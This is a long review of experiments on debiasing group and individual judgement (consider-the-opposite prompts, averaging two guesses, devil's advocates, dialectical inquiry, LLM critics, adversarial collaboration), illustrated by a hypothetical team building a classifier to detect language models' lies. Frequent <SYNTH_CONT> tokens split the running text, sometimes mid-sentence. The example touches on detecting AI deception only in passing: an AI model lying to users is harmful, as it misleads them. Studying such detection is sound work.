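Many research conclusions don't have an obvious opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether any plausible alternative would do. They started from a well-documented effect called explanation bias, in which explaining a hypothetical outcome makes it seem more likely. (This is another reason to check the answers from a premortem before acting on them.)

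In their first study, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each one's answers to a test of risk-taking. The researchers had balanced the answers so that they showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Finally, the students rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

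Students who had explained only why risk-takers do better gave an average rating of 10.12, and those who had explained only why they do worse gave 5.87. Groups that had explained two of the three possibilities had average ratings between 8.24 and 8.93, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. A student who had explained why risk-takers do better could therefore correct for it by explaining why risk-taking makes no difference, without arguing that risk-takers do worse. In a later study, Hirt and Markman found that the effect of explaining an alternative depended on how plausible it seemed.

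This makes the prompt easier to use, but the control group shows a limit. Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.24, so the second explanation had removed only the bias that the first had created. The students seem to have arrived believing that bold firefighters do a little better, and they still believed it at the end.

The reasons students gave for their ratings show the same limit. Those who had explained two possibilities mentioned an average of 1.58 different relationships, including some they had not been asked to explain. Hirt and Markman took this as a sign that these students were considering further alternatives unprompted. But students who had explained nothing mentioned 1.55, so the exercise may only have restored the usual range of ideas. The lie-detection team's assumption that instructed lies are the right thing to study is more like the belief the students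 already held before the study.

### Averaging two guesses from the same person

When the conclusion is a number, a person can consider the opposite, guess again and average the two guesses. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half of them then followed a prompt to assume their first guess was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether those reasons meant it was too early or too late, and guess again. The other half guessed again without the prompt.

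Suppose someone is guessing the date of an event that took place in 1800. They first guess 1780, which is 20 years out, and then 1830, which is 30 years out. The average is 1805, only five years out, although the second guess was worse than the first. The average is closer because the guesses are on opposite sides of the true date, so their errors partly cancel. If the second guess had been 1760, the average would be 1770, 30 years out, which is worse than the first guess alone. When the guesses are on opposite sides, the average is closer than the first guess as long as the second error is less than three times the first.

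By Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with the prompt to consider the opposite and 0.3 points without it. Averaging a person's guess with a random other participant's improved accuracy by 7.1 points, so a prompted second guess helped roughly half as much as someone else's guess.

However, the advantage of the prompt is in doubt. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students without the prompt had repeated their first guess about 20% of the time, against less than 1% with it. A repeated guess can't improve the average, and the original measure was sensitive to the number of repeats. They instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

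Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people really are reluctant to change their guesses, so there is no need to exclude this reluctance when measuring accuracy. They also accepted that the advantage of the consider-the-opposite prompt depends on the measure. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses from one person helps, but these data don't show whether the second guess needs to be deliberately opposed to the first. Waiting between guesses may also work, since Herzog and Hertwig (2014) describe an earlier experiment in which a delay made the errors in the two guesses more independent.

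Averaging two guesses can't remove an error they share. A researcher on the lie-detection team might guess twice how well the classifier would do on a new batch of lies. If she pictures instructed lies both times, averaging will only improve her estimate of how well it detects instructed lies.

### When the counterarguments won't come

Someone who takes the prompt seriously may try to list as many counterarguments as possible. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that this can strengthen the original view. The study was about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and some read no outcome.

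In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely one side's victory had been:

| What the students knew and did | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, tried to list 2 ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew who won, tried to list 10 ways | 68% |

The students who tried to list ten ways the war could have gone differently came up with the most, nearly nine on average, yet they were also the most convinced that the actual result had been likely. They found the task much harder than the others did, and Sanna and colleagues think they took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many such ways. The exercise also backfired in the first experiment, with 56 students. In a follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, it no longer backfired when people attributed the difficulty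 to their own lack of knowledge.

A careful research team could easily make the same mistake. If the lead asks for ten reasons why the classifier's accuracy might not matter and everyone gets stuck after three, the team may take this as a sign that the result is sound. But they could be stuck because they have all spent most of a year with the same dataset.

This result warrants caution. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* records eight retracted papers by Sanna, who resigned from the University of Michigan after another psychologist reported odd statistical patterns in his work. The 2002 paper is not among them. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine effects from his unretracted papers, including this one, and found that all nine were larger than one standard deviation, which is unusual for this kind of research.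 It also reports no credible replications under the same conditions. Norbert Schwarz replied that he had no reason to think the patterns wouldn't replicate, because they fit many other studies, but he had not been present when the experiments were run. Separate experiments on beliefs that persist after a debriefing did find a similar backfire.

The proposed explanation is also disputed. It relies on the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by the examples themselves. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, of which publication bias might account for up to a third. In the original 1991 study, people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve examples of their own assertiveness than after recalling six, but two large attempts to repeat this finding failed.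 Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments in a large national sample, and only this one failed. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports another failure with 661 people. In most of that paper's studies, people found the harder task harder, but this had no detectable effect on their judgments.

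The backfire is therefore a plausible risk that nobody has firmly established. The basic advice has held up better, and Roese and Vohs (2012) still concluded in their review that considering alternative explanations can reduce hindsight bias. A team can easily guard against the backfire by asking for two or three good reasons instead of ten. That number fits with Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, in which people who had to list every reason they could find wrote only about three per question.

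### Finding a hidden rule

These experiments measured judgments about facts, dates and past events, whereas researchers also have to decide what to test next. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* comes closer to that kind of decision. Participants played cards to discover a hidden rule about which card could follow which. Those told to disprove their own hypotheses made fewer plays that would confirm them, but did not discover significantly more rules than people given no instructions.

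Two other groups did discover more. People in one were told to try to disprove their hypotheses and to consider several at once. In the other, each person had a partner assigned to try to disprove that person's hypotheses. Looking for contrary evidence doesn't seem to be enough if the person has no other hypothesis to turn to. Similarly, a lie-detection researcher who doubts the classifier might need a second idea about what it is detecting, such as a willingness to play a part.

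Training may also carry over to practical decisions. Sellier et al. (2019) found that people who had played a training game made better decisions in a business case, apparently because they did less to confirm their first hypothesis. But the game included warnings, practice and personal feedback, so its success doesn't show that a one-line prompt would work as well.

### Choosing which claim to reverse

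Suppose the lie-detection team tries the prompt in month ten. Their conclusion is "the classifier is accurate", so they look for reasons why it might not be. They notice that some of the test prompts are nearly identical to the training prompts, that they only ran the experiment once, and that a few of the labels look wrong. They fix all this and run the classifier again, and it's still accurate. As in the ordinary premortem, they have fixed real faults without noticing that they are now detecting a different kind of lie from the one they set out to detect.

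Now suppose the claim on the whiteboard is "this accuracy bears on whether the model deceives its users". The team has to look for reasons why the accuracy might not bear on that. Someone is quite likely to say that the model only lied because the team told it to.

The people and the prompt are the same in both cases, and only the second claim exposes the swap. But a team that has drifted without noticing is unlikely to have written that claim on the whiteboard, because anyone who can write "instructed lies are a good stand-in for ordinary ones" has almost noticed the problem already. The prompt could still help that person take the doubt seriously, but it can't do much for a team in which nobody has thought of the claim. Participants in the experiments never had to find the claim, because the experimenters gave them the question and the possible outcomes.

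The team could partly remedy this by reversing its largest public claim. It plans to call its work a report on detecting deception, so it could look for reasons why the work does not detect deception. This would get people thinking beyond the accuracy figure, but it works only if the title still describes the original aim.

The team can also borrow the wording from Lord and colleagues' first experiment, which reverses the result and leaves the claim alone. The team asks what it would have concluded if the classifier had done no better than chance. Someone might answer that this wouldn't have meant much, because a lie told on request is an odd sort of lie. That person has stated the missing claim without having to look for it. The team then needs to explain why a success on instructed lies should count if a failure wouldn't.

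None of the experiments tested this use of the prompt, and it could mislead in both directions. People are good at making excuses for imaginary failures, so an excuse doesn't prove that the measure is bad. The team might also reasonably say that a failure would have been bad news, because a classifier that can't spot a blatant lie will probably miss a subtle one. That answer shouldn't reassure them, because passing an easy test is only weak evidence that a method can do the harder job, even though failing it can be strong evidence that the method doesn't work.

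## Devil's advocates, real dissenters and debates over assumptions

If a researcher can't find the right claim to reverse, a colleague might find it for her. A group that doesn't want to leave this to chance can appoint a devil's advocate. Experiments mostly suggest that an advocate is better than no critic, and that a colleague who really disagrees is better than an advocate. But in nearly all of these experiments, the critic and the group argued over the answer to a question that both sides accepted.

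### Making it someone's job to object

The role of devil's advocate comes from the Catholic Church, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). From 1587 the Church had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It abolished the traditional position in 1983, when it streamlined the process. For Mother Teresa's case it invited a sincere critic instead of assigning one: the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud. The Church listened to him and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

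Companies and research groups appoint devil's advocates because voicing doubts can be risky. In month ten, the new engineer on the lie-detection team would have to tell the people who built the dataset that it contains the wrong lies. If the lead appoints her devil's advocate, objecting becomes her job, and her colleagues have less reason to think her disloyal. The role mainly helps with one of the four steps from an objection to a changed project, which is saying the objection aloud. It may also help her think of an objection, because an advocate has to prepare something.

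The role doesn't remove all the social risk of disagreeing. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, note from earlier research that advocates may still worry about whether the group accepts them. They may also argue weakly for a position they don't believe. The role that protects advocates also makes their objections easier to dismiss, because colleagues know they would have objected to any plan. If the engineer raises a doubt she has had for months, the others could mistake it for part of the role.

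### The same script from a believer and an actor

In 2001 Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments that tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. They kept the critic's words the same and changed only what the listeners knew about the critic.

The earlier experiment used a personal injury case. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest more than $525,000. The researchers knew from testing the case beforehand that people would choose a low figure, and everyone chose one under $150,000.

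Each participant then read the other three people's arguments on her screen, but the researchers had written all of them in advance. Two of the others always agreed with her. In one condition the third person, B, agreed as well. In another, B sincerely favoured high compensation. In the last, B made the same arguments, but only because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. The researchers counted the thoughts and sorted them by which side they favoured and by whether they were the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read.

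People who faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did, so the advocate seems to have led them to bolster it. If the same thing happened on the lie-detection team, a devil's advocate would leave the team with more reasons for using instructed lies.

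There is a sensible reason to pay more attention to a sincere critic. Suppose one in five projects like this has drifted. A colleague speaks up unprompted in 30% of the drifted projects and 10% of the sound ones. If she does speak up, the chance that the project has drifted rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 43%

An appointed advocate objects to every project, so the mere fact that she objects leaves the chance at 20%. Her colleagues can learn something only from the content of what she says. (These figures are invented.)

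The later experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that she disagreed with the position she argued, or knew that she agreed with it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the researchers typed the dissent from the same script in every condition. The participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

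Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure. Asking an advocate to play the role removed the benefit even when listeners knew she believed what she was arguing. If they had been weighing the critic's real opinion, she should have worked about as well as the sincere dissenter. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

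The engineer is in this position. Even if the lead appoints her because she has doubts, and tells the team so, her colleagues may still react as if she had none.

But neither experiment followed a group to a real decision. Both measured thoughts and solutions that people wrote down individually, and a longer list of creative solutions need not contain a better one. A scripted advocate also can't follow up a weak answer, which is much of what a good advocate does. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, warn that the effect of a differing opinion on an individual may not carry over to people who argue with each other in a group. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, conclude from a review of the research, some of it Nemeth's own, that dissent should be authentic if it is to stimulate divergent thinking.

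A team in which everybody agrees has no sincere dissenter. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz asked Nemeth about a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital that might help such a team. After the firm has chosen a stock to buy, someone spends several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, and then has to answer questions about them. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter, though she gives no test of it. The idea is plausible because someone who spends days on the case against a plan may come to believe part of it, which is less likely after ten minutes of playing devil's advocate.

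### Disagreement that existed before the meeting

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real dissent with contrived dissent in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, and each person first chose an alternative alone. The researchers then formed discussion groups of three, either from people who had all made the same choice or from a majority and a minority. Within each kind, only some groups used a devil's advocate.

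It measured how one-sidedly the groups looked for further information. Groups tend to choose material that supports the alternative they already favour. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than a devil's advocate did, and confidence was an important part of the explanation. Presumably people who had just learned that a colleague disagreed with them felt less sure, and so were more willing to read the other side.

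The lie-detection team has a similar choice about which experiment to run next. It can test the classifier on another thousand instructed lies, which will probably support the result, or on a few dozen spontaneous lies, which may not. The experiment above suggests that the team is more likely to run the test on spontaneous lies if a member actually expects the classifier to fail than if a member has been told to argue that it will.

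The evidence for a devil's advocate is better when the alternative is no critic at all, which is the choice managers usually face. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues also accept that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions, but they point out that the dissent itself may not be the cause, because both techniques also structure the discussion. This distinction matters more for detecting drift than for a manager who only wants a better decision, since a group can have a more orderly discussion without noticing that it is addressing the wrong question.

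Their own experiment tested whether a dissenter has to be right. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. The researchers gave some information to everyone and some to only one person, so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups are bad at this kind of problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile. In the original 1985 study, 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was spread among the members.

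Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started with different favourites succeeded significantly more often, even when all the favourites were wrong, and did better still if someone had preferred the best candidate from the start. A single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Dissent helped mainly because it made groups discuss the case more intensively, and to a lesser extent because it made their discussion less biased.

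This is encouraging for a team that has drifted, because its members' knowledge is often divided in a similar way. On the lie-detection team, one person wrote the prompts and knows how bluntly they instruct the model to lie, another helped write the proposal, and a third has talked to a company that wants to catch models misleading its customers. A colleague who argues, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier only recognises the wording of the prompts could get the three of them to share what they know.

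Dissent doesn't always help, though. In the 1985 study, groups with conflicting preferences chose the best candidate no more often than the rest (12% against 24%). In a 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers, groups with one dissenter chose the best candidate only 5% of the time. All these groups knew that their job was to choose the best candidate.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied something closer to drift: sticking with a losing course of action, or putting more into it. Participants first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then put them in groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

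The combination makes some sense, because a real dissenter has something to say and a formal role for criticism may stop the others from hurrying past it. A research team could copy this by first finding out who has doubts and then setting aside time for criticism. But a group that escalates is ignoring bad news, while the lie-detection team gets good news every week because its accuracy keeps going up. A critic on that team would have to persuade the others that this success doesn't count.

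### A counterplan built on opposite assumptions

Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed for business planning in 1969, is more systematic than devil's advocacy, in which the advocate can attack whatever comes to mind. The planners first identify what the current plan assumes. They then replace those assumptions with opposite ones and use the same data to build the best plan they can. Advocates of each plan debate in front of the managers, who are supposed to come away understanding the problem better and may choose neither plan.

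Here is how the lie-detection team might begin:

| Assumption in the plan | Opposite assumption | What the counterplan would do |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies whenever the prompt tells it to | The model sometimes ignores the prompt | Check a sample of the labels by hand |
| One language model is enough | Models differ in how they represent a lie | Repeat the work on two more models |
| A lie told on request is like a lie the model tells unasked | The two have little in common | Collect spontaneous lies before doing anything else |

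The last row would expose the substitution. The method is attractive because the team reverses every assumption on the list, so an assumption gets reversed even if nobody doubts it. The team only has to list the right claim among the others, whereas a consider-the-opposite prompt requires the team to pick it out.

That can still be hard, because people rarely list assumptions they don't know they are making. Ian Mitroff, who wrote about the error of the third kind, worked with Mason and others on a method for uncovering them called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. Participants split into groups that are likely to see the problem differently. Each group lists the plan's stakeholders, meaning everyone who affects the plan or is affected by it, and asks what has to be true of each of them for the plan to succeed. It rates these assumptions by importance and certainty. The groups then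 debate the ones that matter most and try to agree on a new plan.

The question about stakeholders looks particularly useful for revealing drift. The team would have to ask what must be true of a company that buys the detector. One answer is that the lies the company needs to catch are similar to the ones in the dataset. A team member could write that down while thinking about customers, without meaning to criticise the dataset.

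The ratings are a weak point, because a group will want to spend its time on assumptions it rates as important and uncertain. A team that has drifted without noticing would probably rate the similarity between the two kinds of lie as important but certain, and move on to the number of models. It would be safer to debate every important assumption, however sure the team feels.

### Scoring the assumptions

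Several experiments measured the quality of the assumptions that groups identified. This is the most relevant measure for detecting drift in the research on devil's advocates, because replacing the target problem with an easier one nearly always depends on the assumption that the two are close enough.

The best-known comparison is a 1986 laboratory study by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan. Groups worked on a strategic decision using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

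The last finding is a drawback, because accepting an objection is one of the steps toward changing the project. A debate could bring out the right assumption but leave the team less inclined to act on it. However, Niederman and DeSanctis found that formal argument left teams more satisfied and more committed, so the drawback may depend on how the group conducts the argument.

A better average score could just mean that some groups had more capable members. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, checked this by comparing each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or a devil's advocate produced significantly better assumptions and recommendations than their members' average, but consensus groups did not. On this measure, then, reaching consensus gained a group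 little over picking one of its members at random.

It is less clear which form of conflict to choose. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task without a clear structure, which also describes a lot of research. This time the devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions than the groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan.

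Stone and colleagues had also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinctions a person makes when thinking. Groups with a devil's advocate and members low in complexity made worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. With two techniques and two levels of complexity, there were only about six groups of each kind, so chance may explain the reversal of the 1986 result. The task may also explain it. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, which compared the two techniques with relying on proposals from staff experts, noted that researchers had been getting conflicting results for years. Schwenk tried to resolve the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989). In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*,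 Valacich and Schwenk looked back over more than 20 years of research and concluded that both techniques improve on the expert approach.

The experiments don't quite show that a group that surfaces better assumptions is more likely to surface the one that hides a substitution, though it should be. The groups received a case about a company and a decision to make. A group could score well with ten sound assumptions about prices, competitors and demand without ever asking whether that was the decision the company needed to make. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson's complaint about these techniques applies here too.

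A fairer test would use a half-finished project that has already drifted, and count how many groups list the belief that connects the easier measure to the original aim. Dialectical inquiry would be worth the extra hours if it more than doubled that number, but a research team could skip it if the method only produced longer lists about prices.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model doesn't have social standing in a group to protect, so several research teams have used one as a devil's advocate. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, 350 people in 120 small groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. A separate AI system called RiskComp gave a prediction for every defendant. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes. In the experiment,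 its predictions were correct for only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one of four versions, all based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The advocate argued either against RiskComp's prediction or against the majority of the group, and it either posted a few questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate than those with no advocate (p = .047, which is not strong evidence since four versions were tested). Arguing against the group's own majority had no significant effect. People were apparently more willing to hear criticism of a machine than of their own judgment. The members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' contributions, so a team could easily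 drop a useful critic because the meetings felt bad.

Where the improvement occurred is even more relevant to drift. It came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. For the kind missing from its training data, where people most needed to distrust it, the advocate made no reliable difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because the advocate had only RiskComp's prediction to go on and knew nothing about its training data. The lie-detection team could make the same mistake by showing its own advocate only the accuracy figure. The advocate could question the figure, but would have to know where the lies came from to notice that the classifier had learned from a different kind of lie.

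GPT-3.5 was a weak model by current standards. Its output was sometimes repetitive or included demands for information that nobody had, and some groups made fun of it. Later experiments used stronger models and looked more closely at what happens to people with unpopular opinions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the juniors a bold one, and the juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with GPT-4o. In half the groups, GPT-4o regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as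 if they were its own ideas.

When the model only posted its own counterarguments, the juniors rated the overall experience at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. One said it had helped not to be the only person who stood out. With the private channel, which the researchers had expected to protect the juniors, that rating fell to 2.92, and their sense of psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17. The juniors had watched the seniors dismiss their ideas, which now seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

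The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. This shows that the juniors' happiness had little to do with their influence, though it isn't necessarily a failure, since neither option was correct. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) seems to describe part of the same experiment, because some of the juniors' remarks nearly match. One junior in that paper saw no point in the AI if the outcome was going to be the same. So a research lead should be careful with a survey in which everyone says the AI critic improved the atmosphere.

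Nemeth found that advocates who were playing a role failed to get people thinking. In the private channel, the dissent was sincere, but the system hid who held it, and the seniors still discounted it. If the new engineer passes her doubt about the dataset through a chatbot, she may avoid an awkward meeting but lose most of her chance of being believed.

The strongest result so far comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three worked on a hidden-profile task about hiring a faculty member. In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate if the group was agreeing too fast. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer. All three members chose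 the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without.

This is a large improvement, and it shows that a facilitator can help without knowing the answer. It doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because the model combined it with summaries and nudges. A summary alone may help people trying to keep track of ten attributes for each of three candidates. Participants rated the version of the model that addressed the whole group higher than the private version on every item, but the difference was not significant for whether it raised useful alternatives or counterarguments.

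The instructions also defined the "best" candidate as the one with the most exceptional ratings, so the participants knew what standard to apply. Between them they had all the information they needed, and they only had to share it. A team whose project has drifted may have shared all the relevant facts and still be judging them by the wrong standard. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

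### Critics who accept the question

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested an AI critic on a task where people were free to rethink the goal. The study asked 45 design students to improve a city website on which residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their own work. Another third followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. For the rest, an AI agent attacked their proposal from the point of view of those people, in a deliberately adversarial tone. All 45 students then revised their drafts.

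Students who reviewed their own work edited an average of 0.53 ideas, compared with 1.60 for those who followed the written steps and 1.93 for those who faced the agent. Students in the latter two groups also said they had reconsidered what makes a design effective more than the self-review group did, with an average rating of 5.47 out of 7 in each group, compared with 4.00. One student had planned a chatbot that would answer every question online. The agent objected that some older people don't use computers or smartphones, and the student changed the chatbot so that it passed people on to the city's call centre.

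But all three groups gave low ratings for having reframed the design goal, and they said the direction of their design had changed little (3.07 to 3.33 out of 7, with no significant difference between groups). The student building a chatbot improved it with the agent's help but did not switch to a different kind of design. Professional designers whom Han and Martelaro interviewed before building the agent had wanted, among other things, help with reframing goals entirely.

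Many students may have rightly felt that the goal didn't need changing, since it came from a written brief and the session lasted only 90 minutes. None of them had spent a year moving away from it. The experiment therefore can't show that a critic would miss a real substitution, but it does show that a critic can lead people to reconsider a lot without reconsidering their goal.

The same thing could easily happen to the lie-detection team. Suppose the lead appoints the team's best statistician as devil's advocate in month ten. She raises much the same faults as the ordinary premortem, in the prompts, the labels and the choice of models, and the team spends a month dealing with them. She never mentions that the model lied because it was told to. Her job was to attack the result, and she has always understood the result as accuracy on instructed lies.

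Sincerity wouldn't necessarily help. Another colleague might honestly believe that a much simpler classifier that reads only the model's answers would do just as well, and might say so every week. This colleague would have the conviction that Nemeth recommends, but would still be arguing about how to detect instructed lies. The sincere dissenter in the personal injury experiment likewise wanted a larger payment and didn't dispute that the group's task was to set one. The experiments varied whether critics meant what they said, but not whether they questioned the problem.

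People who sincerely question the problem may also be rare inside the team. Researchers mostly join projects they think are worth doing, so someone who thought it was pointless to study instructed lies would probably have chosen another project. A newcomer like the engineer is a partial exception because she took the job before she knew how the dataset was made. A lead who wants authentic dissent could start by asking her privately what seemed odd when she arrived, before assigning anyone to play devil's advocate.

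The lead could also change the advocate's instructions by telling the statistician to assume that the accuracy is real and argue that it doesn't matter. The statistician could then no longer use objections about prompts and labels, and would have to look for a different kind. This resembles the premortem in which the paper succeeds but the target problem remains unsolved. It is just as untested, and the team would again need to check her case before acting on it.

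The design experiment suggests aiming the devil's advocate at the ideas people most want to protect. The students who faced the agent could move parts of their proposal into a frame to show that they wanted no more criticism of them, and 11 of the 15 put existing ideas there. Several protected their decision to use a chatbot or AI. Another student wrote down a principle, "prioritize efficiency", and protected that. They had reasons, and a project that reopens every decision will never finish. Still, a lead could find these ideas by asking everyone on the team to name one thing that the devil's advocate should leave alone. On the lie-detection team, several people would probably name the dataset.

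## Adversarial collaboration between researchers who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, the critic has to agree to the test before anyone runs it, and so has influence over what the project measures. A team that only listens to a devil's advocate or a sincere dissenter can still run the test it had planned. In one case, the collaborators found that a well-known measure of happiness had really measured unhappiness. But participants seldom abandon their views, and two opponents can agree on a test that doesn't address the target problem.

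### Settling the test in advance

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes an eight-step protocol based on one Kahneman had drawn up. It starts when a researcher is tempted to write a critique of someone else's paper and proposes a joint study instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, settling disputes and collecting the data. The two sides then design a first study together. Each side tries to identify results that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes these predictions down so that nobody can misremember them.

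The other rules mostly cover what happens when somebody dislikes the results. Both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment. They agree to publish a single article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig used this approach to study a puzzle about Linda, a woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the error, because it can also mean "or",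 as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the error to disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description and used a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that people would still make the error.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, ran the three experiments. Different people judged each description, and these were their average guesses:

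| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people also judged one unrelated occupation | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: nothing else to judge (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: people ranked and judged five other categories too (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With the clearer phrase, people made the error in the first and third experiments but not in the second. None of the three researchers had expected the unrelated items to matter so much. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions prevent it. The two still disagreed about the explanation. If the researchers had stopped after the first experiment, Kahneman would have appeared to win, and they might never have noticed the effect of the unrelated items.

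Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The error occurred again with Linda but not with a second character, James, and the replication did not support the idea that ambiguity causes the error.

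Mellers and colleagues believed their method was new until Edwin Locke told them otherwise, as an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged. Locke had used a similar method with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, to work on a dispute about goal setting, and the three published the work in 1988.

### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents place the main network towards the back of the brain.

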